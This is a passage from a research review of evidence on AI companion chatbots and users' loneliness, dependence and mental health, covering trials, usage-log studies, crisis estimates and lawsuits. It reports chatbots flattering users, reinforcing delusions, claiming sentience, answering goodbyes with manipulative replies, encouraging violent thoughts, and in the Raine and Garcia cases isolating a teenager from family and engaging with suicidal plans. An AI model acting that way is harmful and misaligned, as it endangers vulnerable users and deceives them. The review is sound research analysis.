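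However, the researchers adjusted these comparisons for how long people talked, which the chatbot's design affected. People with the engaging voice averaged 6.2 minutes a day, against 5.6 for the neutral voice and 4.4 for text. The adjusted figures compare people who talked for equally long, but a company thinking of adding a voice, or a parent worried about one, would want to know the whole effect, including that of the extra minutes. The starting level of dependence has a similar problem. The researchers first measured it after a week of use, so it includes any attachment that formed in the first few days.

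The trial's most often repeated result, in the last row, is that people who used ChatGPT more each day ended up lonelier, more dependent and more likely to show signs of compulsive use, and socialised less. But participants chose how long to talk, so this result doesn't show that longer use caused the harm. A man whose partner leaves him in the second week may well talk to ChatGPT for longer and be lonelier by the fourth. The researchers adjusted for initial loneliness, but that doesn't account for changes during the trial. The analysis of real ChatGPT use that OpenAI published alongside the trial has the same problem. To find out whether time itself does harm, researchers would have to randomly assign some people to five minutes a day and others to an hour.

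Loneliness fell slightly across the whole trial, by 0.02 points, and socialising also fell slightly. The trial had no comparison group that went without a chatbot, so it can't show whether ChatGPT contributed to either change. Fang and colleagues mention holidays and the season as other possible causes.

### Does a chatbot's company ease loneliness?

The trials so far mostly compare one chatbot with another. Others come closer to addressing Tappin's question of what people would have done otherwise.

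*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), by Julian De Freitas and three colleagues, includes the experiment Tappin cites, in which 15 minutes with a chatbot helped about as much as 15 minutes with a stranger. It also includes a week-long trial in which about 400 people talked to a caring companion built on GPT-4 for 15 minutes a day, while about 420 others only rated their loneliness once a day. The dropout rate was 23% in the chatbot group and 14% in the other, probably because talking took much longer than filling in a short survey.

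On a 100-point scale, loneliness averaged 36.6 before a conversation and 30.7 after it (d = 0.20). It fell on all seven days, most on the first. After their conversations, people were also less lonely than the comparison group, clearly so on four of the days.

The relief doesn't seem to have lasted until the next day. Loneliness fell gradually over the week in both groups, and a little faster in the group without a chatbot (1.4 points a day, against 0.9 with one). The chatbot group averaged 36.6 before each conversation, no better than the 33 to 37 that the comparison group reported on the three days for which the paper gives figures. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, accepts that the benefits don't accumulate from one session to the next.

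The evidence for the short-term effect is fairly solid. In another of the 2024 experiments, 1,381 people spent 15 minutes with the companion, an unemotional assistant, or a chatbot that would only help with grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with the companion and 2.1 with the assistant, and didn't change significantly with the limited chatbot. The limited chatbot is a weak comparison, but it didn't make people lonelier, so annoyance with it can't explain the difference. Users felt far more "heard" by the companion than by the assistant (71 points against 25), which may be why it helped more. A last experiment, with 713 people, measured loneliness only afterwards, in case asking beforehand had revealed the study's purpose. The result again favoured the companion (d = 0.40).

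Li, Folk and colleagues (2026), in *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, ran a two-week trial in which 296 first-semester university students each had one daily task: texting another first-year student picked at random, texting a supportive chatbot named Sam, or writing a one-sentence journal entry. Only the students who texted a person became less lonely, and texting the chatbot reduced loneliness no more than writing the journal did, according to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026).

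The findings conflict less than they seem to, because Li told 404 Media that people do feel better straight after talking to an AI. If the comfort wears off within a day, it will show up in a survey taken right after a chat but probably not in one about the whole fortnight. De Freitas objects that the student pairs had met briefly in person beforehand, and that it's unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. Another first-year student can also introduce you to people or come to lunch. The comparison is therefore unfair to the chatbot as a conversation partner, but it still accurately describes what a lonely student gives up by texting Sam instead.

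The most favourable result over several weeks comes from a six-week study, described in De Freitas's review, of a wellness companion for students. Students who got the app were less lonely, reported better well-being and felt more connected to their university than students who got nothing. The comparison group had no activity, so any pleasant daily routine might have produced some of these benefits. Still, a product designed for well-being may do more good than one designed for conversation.

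A 21-day trial of a commercial companion found no such effect. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) had 183 Americans spend at least ten minutes a day either talking to Replika or playing word games such as Wordle, and 155 finished. The two groups didn't differ significantly in loneliness, in a broad measure of social health, or in how they thought the activity had affected their relationships. But with about 78 people in each group, the trial had a good chance of detecting only effects of around 0.45 standard deviations or larger, so it could easily have missed one the size of Ibrahim's.

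The Replika group reported a stronger wish for company and support after one week (1.95 against 1.46 on a five-point scale) and after two, but not after three. It's unclear whether this is a good sign, because the questions asked whether people wanted or needed someone to talk to "right now", and people could say yes because they had become more interested in having friends or because they felt worse. People with mental health problems, high loneliness or low self-esteem didn't report larger effects on their relationships than others did.

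Guingrich and Graziano are more concerned about people who saw Replika as humanlike, because those people reported larger effects on their relationships. But those people mostly described the effects as good, and the researchers didn't randomise how humanlike Replika seemed. Their paper also summarises a five-week trial by Chandra and colleagues, in which 89 people had personal conversations with a general chatbot every day and 60 carried on as normal. The people who had the daily conversations became more attached to the chatbot but not more dependent on it.

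### Would people come back without being paid?

Retention matters most to a company, and most of these trials can't measure it because they paid people to return. Guingrich and Graziano got some evidence by contacting their participants four weeks after the payments stopped. Among those who replied, 14 of 65 in the Replika group had used it again, compared with 40 of 65 in the word-game group who had played again. Six were still using Replika, and 26 were still playing word games.

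Replika was worse than a crossword at keeping users, even though it answered 31% of test goodbyes with a manipulative reply in De Freitas's audit. This is evidence that companion apps don't hook everyone who tries them. But researchers had told these people to use Replika, and a company only needs its companion app to appeal to enough of the people who go looking for one.

Flattery seems to have a wider appeal. In the last of Ibrahim's studies, 500 people each had three short exchanges with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, without knowing which was which, and then picked the one they would most like to go on talking to. The sycophantic chatbot was picked by 54.6%, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

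Kirk found that the appeal of warmth faded, which is a reason to distrust a choice people make after a few messages. In Ibrahim's three-week trial, though, people kept rating the sycophantic chatbot as more helpful and understanding than the neutral one until the end. If a company loses approval by removing flattery, as Naveed and Fain's results suggest, the loss would probably last at least a few weeks, at least for advice on personal matters.

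### What the trials cover and whom they miss

| Trial | People | Length | Comparison | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* | 676 of 826 finished | 1 week | Companion or daily survey only | Less lonely after each chat (d = 0.20), with no build-up |
| Li and colleagues | 296 students | 2 weeks | Chatbot, human peer or journal | Only texting a peer reduced loneliness |
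| Guingrich and Graziano | 155 of 183 finished | 3 weeks | Replika or word games | No significant effect on loneliness or social health |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 1,364; 84–90% finished | 3 weeks | Sycophantic, neutral, challenging or no chatbot | Sycophantic against neutral: less satisfied with social contact (d = 0.20), same time with others |
| Fang and colleagues | 981 of 2,539 finished | 4 weeks | Text or voice; type of topic | Slightly less dependence with voice at equal use |
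| Kirk and colleagues | 1,820 of 2,028 finished | 4 weeks | Five levels of warmth | More attachment with warmth, no effect on well-being |

Researchers can learn almost nothing about rare but serious harms from a trial of this size. Suppose that none of the 1,996 people who used Kirk's chatbot for up to four weeks came to serious harm. By a standard rule of thumb, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,996, or about 1 in 670. Among ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users, that would be 1.8 million people. Researchers also watch over participants and tell them where to get help, which makes serious harm less likely in a trial than in ordinary use. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) argues that the danger is greatest for people with existing mental health conditions, whose delusions a chatbot may reinforce over very long conversations. A general sample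 may include few such people.

The participants were adults, and the youngest group was probably Li's first-year students. Nothing here shows how a 14-year-old responds to a jealous companion.

Participants also spent little time with the chatbots. The heaviest user in Fang's trial averaged 28 minutes a day, while Apptopia estimates that the heaviest tenth of Grok's users spend nearly two hours a day. No trial lasted longer than six weeks, so the trials could not have detected an effect that takes a year to build up or wear off.

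Perhaps the largest gap in the evidence concerns people who chose the product themselves. In Fang's trial, 71.5% of participants had never used a companion chatbot. Someone who downloads Replika after a bereavement may get much more comfort from it than a paid volunteer does, and may find it much harder to give up. Nearly a fifth of 14,440 App Store reviews of Replika mentioned loneliness, and 89% of those were positive, although disappointed users may have deleted the app without writing a review. Researchers can't ethically assign people to years of attachment, so they have mostly followed people who were already attached. *Living with AI Companions* (2026), for example, surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, 439 of whom answered again about a year later.

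## Usage logs, surveys and follow-up studies

Usage logs and surveys cover the heavy, long-term use that trials miss, because they mostly come from people who chose a chatbot themselves and use it for as long as they like. But because researchers did not assign that use, a difference between heavy and light users may come from the chatbot, from the kind of person who uses it heavily, or from a difficult period in that person's life.

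### Emotional use of ChatGPT

Beginning in late 2024, Phang, Lampe and colleagues used a language model to search more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations for signs of emotion (*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, 2025). No employee read the conversations. The model answered set questions about each one, such as whether the user sounded lonely or whether ChatGPT used a pet name like "honey".

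"Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT" focused on people who talk to ChatGPT aloud. It defined heavy users as those who had ranked among the top 1,000 senders of voice messages on at least one day. Of the heavy users, about 6,000 used mostly English, and most of these showed any given sign of emotional engagement rarely or never. Only the top tenth showed it regularly, and a few people showed it in more than half of their conversations. The signs increased over time for only a minority.

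A group this small disappears in an average. If one user in a hundred made ChatGPT their main confidant and everyone else carried on as before, OpenAI's overall figures would barely move. In OpenAI and MIT Media Lab's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT*, the researchers give the same warning and describe emotional engagement as rare. (Their figure of "nearly 40 million" interactions seems to count the automatic checks, of which there were about 36 million, rather than conversations.)

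In a separate set of about 400,000 logged conversations, most emotional cues appeared three to ten times as often when people spoke as when they typed. But in the MIT trial, which assigned people to voice or text at random, typed conversations contained more emotional cues. People who want to talk about their feelings probably prefer to do it aloud, which would produce the gap in the logs even if speaking did not make people more emotional.

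### Handing over judgement to Claude

People can rely too much on a chatbot without sounding lonely or affectionate. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for such reliance in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They rated three risks: that the user would come away with false beliefs, that the user was leaving moral judgements to Claude, and that Claude was making decisions or writing messages that should express the user's own values.

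Severe cases of the first risk, such as Claude confirming a belief in a government plot, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Severe cases of the other two were rarer. Moderate or severe risk of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but in less than 1% of those about software development, which accounted for around 40% of use.

Evidence that a risk had come true was rarer still. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of it. In another 0.018%, users had acted against their own values on Claude's advice. Some had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude drafted, then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". These figures probably miss many cases, since people have little reason to tell a chatbot that its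 advice went badly.

The count of severe cases may be too high, however. A Claude model rated the conversations, and over 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's on a four-level scale. A one-level difference could mean that the model rated a conversation severe when a person would have rated it moderate. Because moderate cases are more common than severe ones, even occasional errors like this could noticeably inflate the severe count.

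Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For all three risks, interactions with moderate or severe risk had a higher share of thumbs-up than average, as did those in which the user had adopted a false belief. Ratings were well below average only where users had acted or made judgments against their own values, often with signs of regret. Ratings can miss harm that users don't notice, since someone who now believes in a conspiracy has no reason to complain.

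A company that trained on these ratings alone would therefore reward some conversations that mislead people. The comparison doesn't show that the risky behaviour itself earned the approval, because users rated whole conversations and didn't see alternative replies. The researchers also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. When they used it to pick the best of up to 32 replies to each of 360 prompts designed to elicit risky behaviour, the share of risky replies changed little. Training for other qualities seems to have offset the effect of user approval without reversing it.

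Risky conversations became more common in the rated sample between late 2024 and late 2025, increasing sharply around June. The increase also appeared within the riskiest subjects, so a shift in what people discussed doesn't fully explain it. New Claude models came out around then, but users may also have become more willing to confide, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

### How many ChatGPT users show signs of crisis?

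OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates how many users show signs of serious trouble in a given week. ChatGPT then had at least 800 million weekly users, a figure Sharma and colleagues cite. It now has 1.2 billion.

| Possible signs in a given week | Share of users | Out of 800 million | Out of 1.2 billion, if the share is unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
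| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 840,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |

The rows overlap because one person can show several signs. Together they imply that between 1.2 million and 3 million people out of 800 million show at least one sign each week.

When a condition is this rare, small detection errors can greatly distort the estimate. If 5 users in 10,000 showed signs of psychosis or mania, and OpenAI's system caught 4 of them but wrongly flagged 3 other users, it would report 7 in 10,000, or 0.07%. It would report the same share if 14 in 10,000 showed signs and it caught half of them with no false alarms. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false alarms to catch enough real cases, but its announcement gives no error rates. OpenAI also warns that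 the estimates may change materially and that later figures may not be comparable. A lower figure could therefore result from a new definition rather than from better mental health among users.

The estimates also don't show that ChatGPT made anyone ill. Any group of 800 million people includes many who are psychotic or suicidal, and some will mention it to a chatbot they use. To measure ChatGPT's effect, researchers would need to know how the same people were doing before they used it, or how similar people fare without it. The emotional attachment figure is different, since nobody can become attached to ChatGPT without using it. But OpenAI counts only signs of attachment and doesn't establish whether people have tried to cut down their use.

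OpenAI also reported that an update to GPT-5 had reduced replies that broke the company's guidelines on these subjects by 65–80%. That is a large improvement in what ChatGPT writes, if the guidelines are good. Clinicians who judged the replies agreed with one another 71–77% of the time. OpenAI released these results in the same month that Nick Turley complained in his "Code Orange" message that the safer model wasn't connecting with users.

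### Conversations that became delusional

Full chat logs can show how a crisis develops, unlike a percentage of weekly users. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) obtained the full logs of 19 people who said, or whose relatives said, that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. Many came through the Human Line Project, a support group for people with such experiences. The logs contain 391,562 messages from users and chatbots, an average of about 20,600 per person.

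A language model labelled every message using 28 categories that the researchers had developed. Its agreement with the researchers was 0.57, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, nearly as high as their agreement with one another (0.61). It labelled 15.5% of users' messages as showing delusional thinking. Over 80% of the chatbots' messages contained signs of sycophancy, and in 21.2% the chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient. When users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbots encouraged them in about a third of cases.

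The researchers chose these 19 logs because things had gone wrong, and they excluded logs without signs of delusion. They had no comparison group, so it's unclear how unusual the 80% is. A rate of 30% in ordinary conversations would point towards sycophancy as a cause, but a rate of 75% would not. Declarations of love were more common in longer conversations. Moore and colleagues leave open whether affection keeps people talking or people become affectionate after talking for hours.

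The logs are still valuable because they record repeated chatbot failures in conversations far longer than any standard test. Safeguards that work early in a conversation may stop working after thousands of messages.

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) reports that the Human Line Project has documented almost 300 cases of delusional spiraling. The paper bases its causal claim on a mathematical model, in which a chatbot that leans towards agreement can make even a perfectly rational user confident of something false. If that is right, a user doesn't have to be gullible or ill for a spiral to begin. The model can't show how many of the documented cases began that way.

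### Can software recognise overreliance?

To step in before a crisis, a company would need to recognise unhealthy reliance in ordinary conversation. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists 14 behaviours to look for, including treating the AI as a real companion with a life of its own, depending on it for comfort, letting it decide whether one's feelings are justified, claiming that only the AI can meet one's needs, and coming back compulsively. It also lists 35 kinds of harm, from distress and loss of confidence to divorce.

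The researchers applied both lists to 114 conversation histories donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika. They excluded histories that were purely role-play. At least one of the 14 behaviours appeared in 63.2% of the histories, but in only 9.8% of users' messages. As at OpenAI, a few people accounted for much of the total, with five histories containing 61% of the messages that showed these behaviours. Harm appeared in 12 histories, or 10.5%.

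The 63.2% figure is a poor estimate of how many users rely too much on a companion. The two most common behaviours it counts are talking to the AI as a real companion, which is what the apps sell, and sharing private details, which people also do in a diary. Depending on the AI for comfort appeared in only 16 histories, and compulsive return, which suggests that the user finds it hard to stop, appeared once. Nguyen and colleagues stress that no single behaviour establishes dependence or harm. Their lists of harms and behaviours also overlap, since the first includes "dependency" and the second "emotional dependence", so it isn't surprising that harms and behaviours often occur together.

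They then tested how well three freely available language models could find each of the 14 behaviours. For 12 of them, at least one combination of model and instructions met their standard, which balanced finding real cases against avoiding false alarms. No combination found the two rarest behaviours, compulsive return and having no need to talk to others. Picking the best of many combinations on the same data makes the results look somewhat better than they would on new users.

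The bigger problem is that one in five messages in the test sets contained the behaviour, while dependence on the AI for comfort appeared in only about 1.4% of users' messages in the full collection. If a detector caught 80% of real cases and wrongly flagged 5% of other messages, 80% of its flags would be correct on the test sets, but less than a fifth would be correct on the full collection. A company could send flagged users a gentle reminder about seeing friends, but it would be unwise to lock their accounts.

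Nguyen and colleagues recommend responding to patterns that recur and combine, rather than to single messages. In a post on recognising context in sensitive conversations, OpenAI calls risk that becomes clear only over time "a difficult, long-term challenge". The company has tried giving ChatGPT safety summaries to help with this, and in its internal tests users had no meaningful preference between everyday replies with and without them. Companies can apparently add this kind of protection without losing much user approval. A less careful company could also use the same detectors to identify the users who are most attached and therefore most likely to pay.

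### Which comes first, loneliness or the companion?

Researchers have surveyed users about loneliness, which usage logs can't measure well. But a single survey can't show whether using an AI companion makes people lonely or lonely people are more likely to use one.

Users of a companion app can be lonelier than non-users even if the app hasn't changed anyone. In a hypothetical town of 1,000 people, 200 are lonely. Half of the lonely people download the app, and so do 100 of the other 800. Half of the app's users are then lonely, compared with one in eight non-users (100 out of 800), so users are four times as likely to be lonely before the app has had any effect. Researchers call this reverse causation, because loneliness, the supposed effect of using the app, is a cause of using it.

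A second survey a year later helps show whether the app makes people lonely. Suppose that 20 of the 100 users who weren't lonely at first (20%) have become lonely, compared with 70 of the 700 similar non-users (10%). That suggests the app makes some people lonely as well as attracting people who already are. It isn't proof, since some of those 100 users may have downloaded the app because they were about to move to a city where they knew nobody, and the move itself could have made them lonely.

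Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. The results depended on how they measured loneliness. People who increased their social use of chatbots later reported more loneliness on a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but more use didn't predict feeling less connected later. Folk and Dunn suggest that both processes may occur, and urge caution because their analysis was exploratory. The broader measure is also more stable, which is a reason to give its result at least as much weight.

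A 2024 study by Shunsen Huang and colleagues surveyed 3,843 adolescents twice. Anxiety and depression at the first survey predicted dependence on AI at the second, but earlier dependence didn't predict later mental health problems. A teenager's reliance on a chatbot may therefore be a sign of existing anxiety or depression. However, the study covered AI in general, so it can't rule out harm from companions designed to hold a teenager's attention.

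In a one-time survey of 404 regular users of companion chatbots, Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes found that neuroticism, social network size and problematic use predicted loneliness, but the amount of use did not directly predict it.

Some users also report great benefit in surveys. De Freitas summarises a study of 1,006 students who used Replika, about 90% of whom were lonely. Thirty wrote, without being specifically asked, that the app had stopped their suicidal thoughts. Nobody can tell what would have happened to them without it, and a survey of users misses people who quit because the app made them feel worse. But it would be inconsistent to take users' accounts of harm seriously and ignore these.

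### A year with Character.AI

*Living with AI Companions* is one of the few studies to follow established users of a companion app for about a year. The participants were American adults who had already used Character.AI for over a month. The researchers measured how intensively participants used chatbots, how much they used them for companionship and how much they confided in them.

People who used chatbots more at the start tended to use them more a year later, and also to confide in them more and use them more for companionship. By then, 108 people had stopped using chatbots. Among the 331 who continued, the share whose descriptions of the relationship suggested companionship rose from 52% to 66%. Each standard deviation increase in intensity of use roughly doubled the odds of continuing, while using the app mainly for companionship made no detectable difference. This doesn't fit well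 with the idea that companionship itself keeps customers.

How much people used the chatbot at the start wasn't directly associated with their well-being a year later. People whose heavier use continued reported lower well-being, but the association was small. An initial intensity of use one standard deviation higher was associated, through continued use, with well-being about 0.03 standard deviations lower. At the second survey, heavier users also spent less time with other people in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. The researchers interpret this as time with the chatbot replacing time with people.

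That interpretation is uncertain because the researchers asked about time with other people only in the second survey, so they can't tell whether it had fallen. A woman whose closest friend moved away in the spring might see fewer people, talk to Character.AI more and feel worse, all because of the move. The well-being score also included questions about loneliness, belonging and support from others, so it would almost inevitably be partly correlated with time spent with other people.

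Most of the 62.9% of participants who dropped out had left the survey platform, so the researchers couldn't contact them. At the start, those who returned had been less intensive users and less happy than those who didn't. To adjust for this, the researchers used a Heckman correction. They estimated each person's chance of returning from their initial answers and their record on the survey platform, then added a term based on that chance to the main analysis. The method works best with a variable that affects whether people return but not how happy they are, and the number of surveys a person has completed may be a reasonable choice. It can't correct for unrecorded reasons for dropping out, for example if someone found a new partner and left both the platform and the app.

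Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* also describes earlier research by two of the study's authors, in which confiding in a chatbot was associated with worse well-being, although confiding in people usually helps. The researchers suspect this is partly because a chatbot can't confide in return. People who are already struggling may also confide more, which would produce the same pattern.

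### Do motives give an early warning?

Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026), in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, asked whether people's reasons for using AI predict problematic use better than how much they use it. Problematic use meant use that people find hard to control and that interferes with the rest of their lives. They followed up with the 149 people from Chandra and colleagues' five-week trial a year later, and 114 responded.

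The average score was 1.62 on a five-point scale, and only seven people scored above the midpoint. People who had said a year earlier that they used AI at least partly for company, or to escape their problems, scored about half a point higher than those who hadn't. Using AI for entertainment or practical purposes also predicted higher scores. The sample was too small to show that any one motive mattered more than the others.

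Suh and colleagues then estimated how much of the link was explained by emotional use (using AI to manage feelings or overcome difficulties). For people who wanted company, emotional use accounted for 77% of the link and frequency of AI use for 22%. The two shares were estimated separately, so they needn't add up to 100%. But emotional use and problematic use were measured in the same survey. The problematic-use scale also includes questions about turning to AI to relieve helplessness or anxiety, so some of the 77% probably comes from asking people nearly the same thing twice.

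The study also didn't measure problematic use at the beginning. Some people may already have had the problem when they described their motives, in which case the motives weren't an early sign of it. The order is also unclear for loneliness. Loneliness before the trial was unrelated to later problematic use (a correlation of 0.03), but at the follow-up, lonelier people had more problematic use (0.29). Problematic use could have made people lonely, or both could have developed together.

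About 23% of the original participants didn't return. They were younger and more impulsive than those who did, and 74% had a mental health condition, compared with 47% of those who returned. The follow-up may therefore have lost the people most likely to develop problems. Suh and colleagues compared the two groups and adjusted their main results for age, education and mental health, but unlike the Character.AI researchers, they didn't model who would return.

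### Agreement and conflict with the trials

OpenAI's data and the MIT trial both link heavy use to emotional dependence, but they are weak evidence that heavy use causes it, because people in both chose how long to talk. In the MIT trial, Fang and colleagues assigned the voice and type of conversation, and detected no significant effects of either.

In trials, talking to a caring chatbot relieved loneliness within minutes, but Folk and Dunn found that more use predicted greater isolation months later. The relief seems to wear off by the next day, so both findings can be true if chatbot use gradually replaces time with other people. Nobody has yet observed that whole sequence in the same group of users.

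The evidence conflicts most on whether chatbots crowd out other people. In the Character.AI follow-up study, heavier users saw less of other people. In Ibrahim's three-week trial, people with a flattering chatbot spent as much time with others as people with a neutral one, and Guingrich and Graziano found no significant effect of Replika on social health. Chatbots may take longer than three weeks to crowd out other people, or may do so only for people who choose a companion for themselves. It's also possible that the heavier users in the Character.AI study used the chatbot more because their social lives were already shrinking.

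Findings on users' approval also differ. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants liked extra flattery slightly less, whereas Claude's users gave more thumbs-up to conversations that risked misleading them. Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern across subjects, so the subject of the conversation doesn't explain it. Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment is the better guide to what people prefer, because it compared two chatbots on the same kinds of problem. Claude's ratings come from the customers who actually press the button, so they better reflect what a company would collect if it trained on thumbs.

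At OpenAI's rate of 0.15%, only about three of the 2,028 people in Kirk's trial would show signs of suicidal planning in a given week, so the logs and the trials don't conflict on rare crises.

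## Case reports and private lawsuits

Trials are too small to detect rare crises, and usage logs record warning signs but not what happened to the user afterward. Case reports start from a known outcome, such as a death, a hospital stay or an attack on another person. A family, doctor or reporter then goes back through the chats to find out how it happened.

Most of the detail comes from lawsuits, so readers usually see the plaintiffs' side first. Their lawyers choose which messages to quote, and the company answers months later, often with part of its evidence under seal.

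### The main kinds of harm

The best-known lawsuits concern suicide. In early 2026 a San Francisco judge consolidated about a dozen cases against OpenAI. Five of the eight cases described in the lawyers' motion are over the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). In October 2026 lawyers filed another suit, over the death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib. Tech Justice Law (2026), one of the groups behind the suit, writes that he had no history of mental health problems and that ChatGPT led him into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering.

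Other people lost touch with reality. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in May 2025 ChatGPT told a corporate recruiter in Toronto that he had invented a formula that would break the internet, and advised him to warn national security agencies. *You're Not Crazy* (2025), by the psychiatrist Joseph Pierre and colleagues, describes a 26-year-old woman who came to believe she could reach her dead brother through a chatbot, which reassured her with the words in the title. She was also short of sleep and taking prescription stimulants, so the chatbot was one of several plausible causes.

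Sexual conversations with minors are central to the Garcia case, told below. Another lawsuit accuses Character.AI of exposing an 11-year-old girl to explicit content, according to Psychiatric Times' *Preliminary Report on Chatbot Iatrogenic Dangers* (2025), a collection of incidents by a psychiatrist and a student. ("Iatrogenic" harm is harm that comes from treatment.)

A few cases involve violence. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. A lawsuit claims that ChatGPT supported his belief that she was spying on him, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. In Texas, a family alleges that Character.AI told a 17-year-old that killing his parents was a reasonable response to limits on his screen time, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green. In 2023 a British court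 jailed Jaswant Singh Chail, who had entered the grounds of Windsor Castle in 2021 intending to kill the Queen. The court had access to his chats with his Replika companion, which had called his purpose wise.

The last group of cases involves dangerous medical advice. Psychiatric Times mentions a woman with severe mental illness whom ChatGPT persuaded to stop taking her medication. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who replaced table salt with sodium bromide after consulting ChatGPT, and ended up in hospital with paranoia and hallucinations. The doctors never saw his conversation, so they couldn't check what ChatGPT had told him.

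### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, who lived in Florida, began using Character.AI in April 2023, just after he turned 14. He died by suicide on 28 February 2024. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google. Her *Complaint for Wrongful Death and Survivorship* (2024) draws on screenshots of his chats and on his journal.

Setzer talked mostly to characters named after people in *Game of Thrones*, especially one called Daenerys. Several of them engaged in sexual role-play with him, though Garcia says he had mentioned his age in his chats. After he told Daenerys he was having suicidal thoughts, the character kept bringing the subject up. It asked whether he had a plan, and when he voiced doubts it answered, "That's not a reason not to go through with it." In another exchange, which Kevin Roose published in the New York Times, the character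 told him not to talk like that and said it wouldn't let him hurt himself.

In his last messages he promised Daenerys that he would come home, then asked what it would say if he could come right away. The reply was "Please do, my sweet king", according to ABC News' *An AI chatbot pushed a teen to kill himself*. The model was continuing a romance and might have produced the same line for a boy on his way back from school, though it's hard not to read it as encouragement to die, knowing what happened next. The stronger criticism is that the product didn't interrupt the role-play even though he had already talked to this character about suicide.

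The public record is also incomplete. Garcia (2025), in *Testimony of Megan Garcia*, told a Senate committee that her son had written other things in those final minutes. She said her lawyers had read them but she had not been allowed to, because the company claimed them as trade secrets.

Most of the evidence that he was emotionally dependent comes from outside the chats. When his parents took his phone, he looked for old devices, and he once used his mother's computer to open a new account. He spent his snack money on the $9.99 monthly subscription. He wrote in his journal that he couldn't go a single day without the character.

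Garcia argues that the app caused her son's decline. Within two months of starting to use it he had become withdrawn, and he also quit his basketball team. A therapist who saw him five times in late 2023 diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder without knowing that he used Character.AI. This order of events fits Garcia's account, but it would also fit if he was already becoming ill and retreated into the app, which then made things worse.

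Garcia alleges that Character.AI designed its characters to seem human so that people would stay longer. The app showed the three dots that normally mean a person is typing, characters said "Uhm", and many insisted that they were real. Until about July 2024, app stores listed the app as suitable from age 12. Her lawyers also ran tests in which they instructed a character never to kiss anyone, but it kissed the tester after a few exchanges. This result looks more like poor control over the model than a plan to hold users' attention.

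The company disputed part of the chat record. Jerry Ruoti, its head of trust and safety, told CBS News in 2024 that Setzer had rewritten some of the chatbot's replies, including the most graphic ones. Character.AI lets users edit a character's messages. Garcia acknowledges that an "edited" label appears under some messages in the record, and says she can't tell whether the originals were milder or worse. Ruoti's claim doesn't apply to the messages about suicide unless they carry the label too. In court the company mainly argued that free-speech law protected the chatbot's output, a defence that would apply even if everything Garcia alleged were true.

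A judge let the case go ahead in May 2025. In January 2026 Garcia agreed to settle with Character.AI, its founders and Google, and the defendants also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, CNN's Clare Duffy reports. The terms weren't public at the time. The court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*. No court had ruled on whether the chatbot caused her son's death.

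### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a high-school student in California, began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024 for help with geometry, chemistry and Spanish grammar. He died by suicide on 11 April 2025, aged 16. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI that August and quote his chats at length in their *First Amended Complaint*.

By late autumn he was telling ChatGPT about anxiety and suicidal thoughts. In the quoted chats, ChatGPT later gave him information about methods, offered to draft a note, and commented on his preparations in his last hours. It also discouraged him from turning to his family. When he said he was close only to ChatGPT and his brother, it replied that his brother had "only met the version of you you let him see". When he wanted to leave a sign of his plan where someone would find it and stop him, ChatGPT asked him not to and wrote, "Let's make this space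 the first place where someone actually sees you."

The Raines' lawyers count 213 mentions of suicide by Adam and 1,275 by ChatGPT. These counts don't separate encouragement from concern, since a reply that urges someone to call a suicide hotline also mentions suicide. The difference may also partly reflect length, because chatbots usually write much more than their users do.

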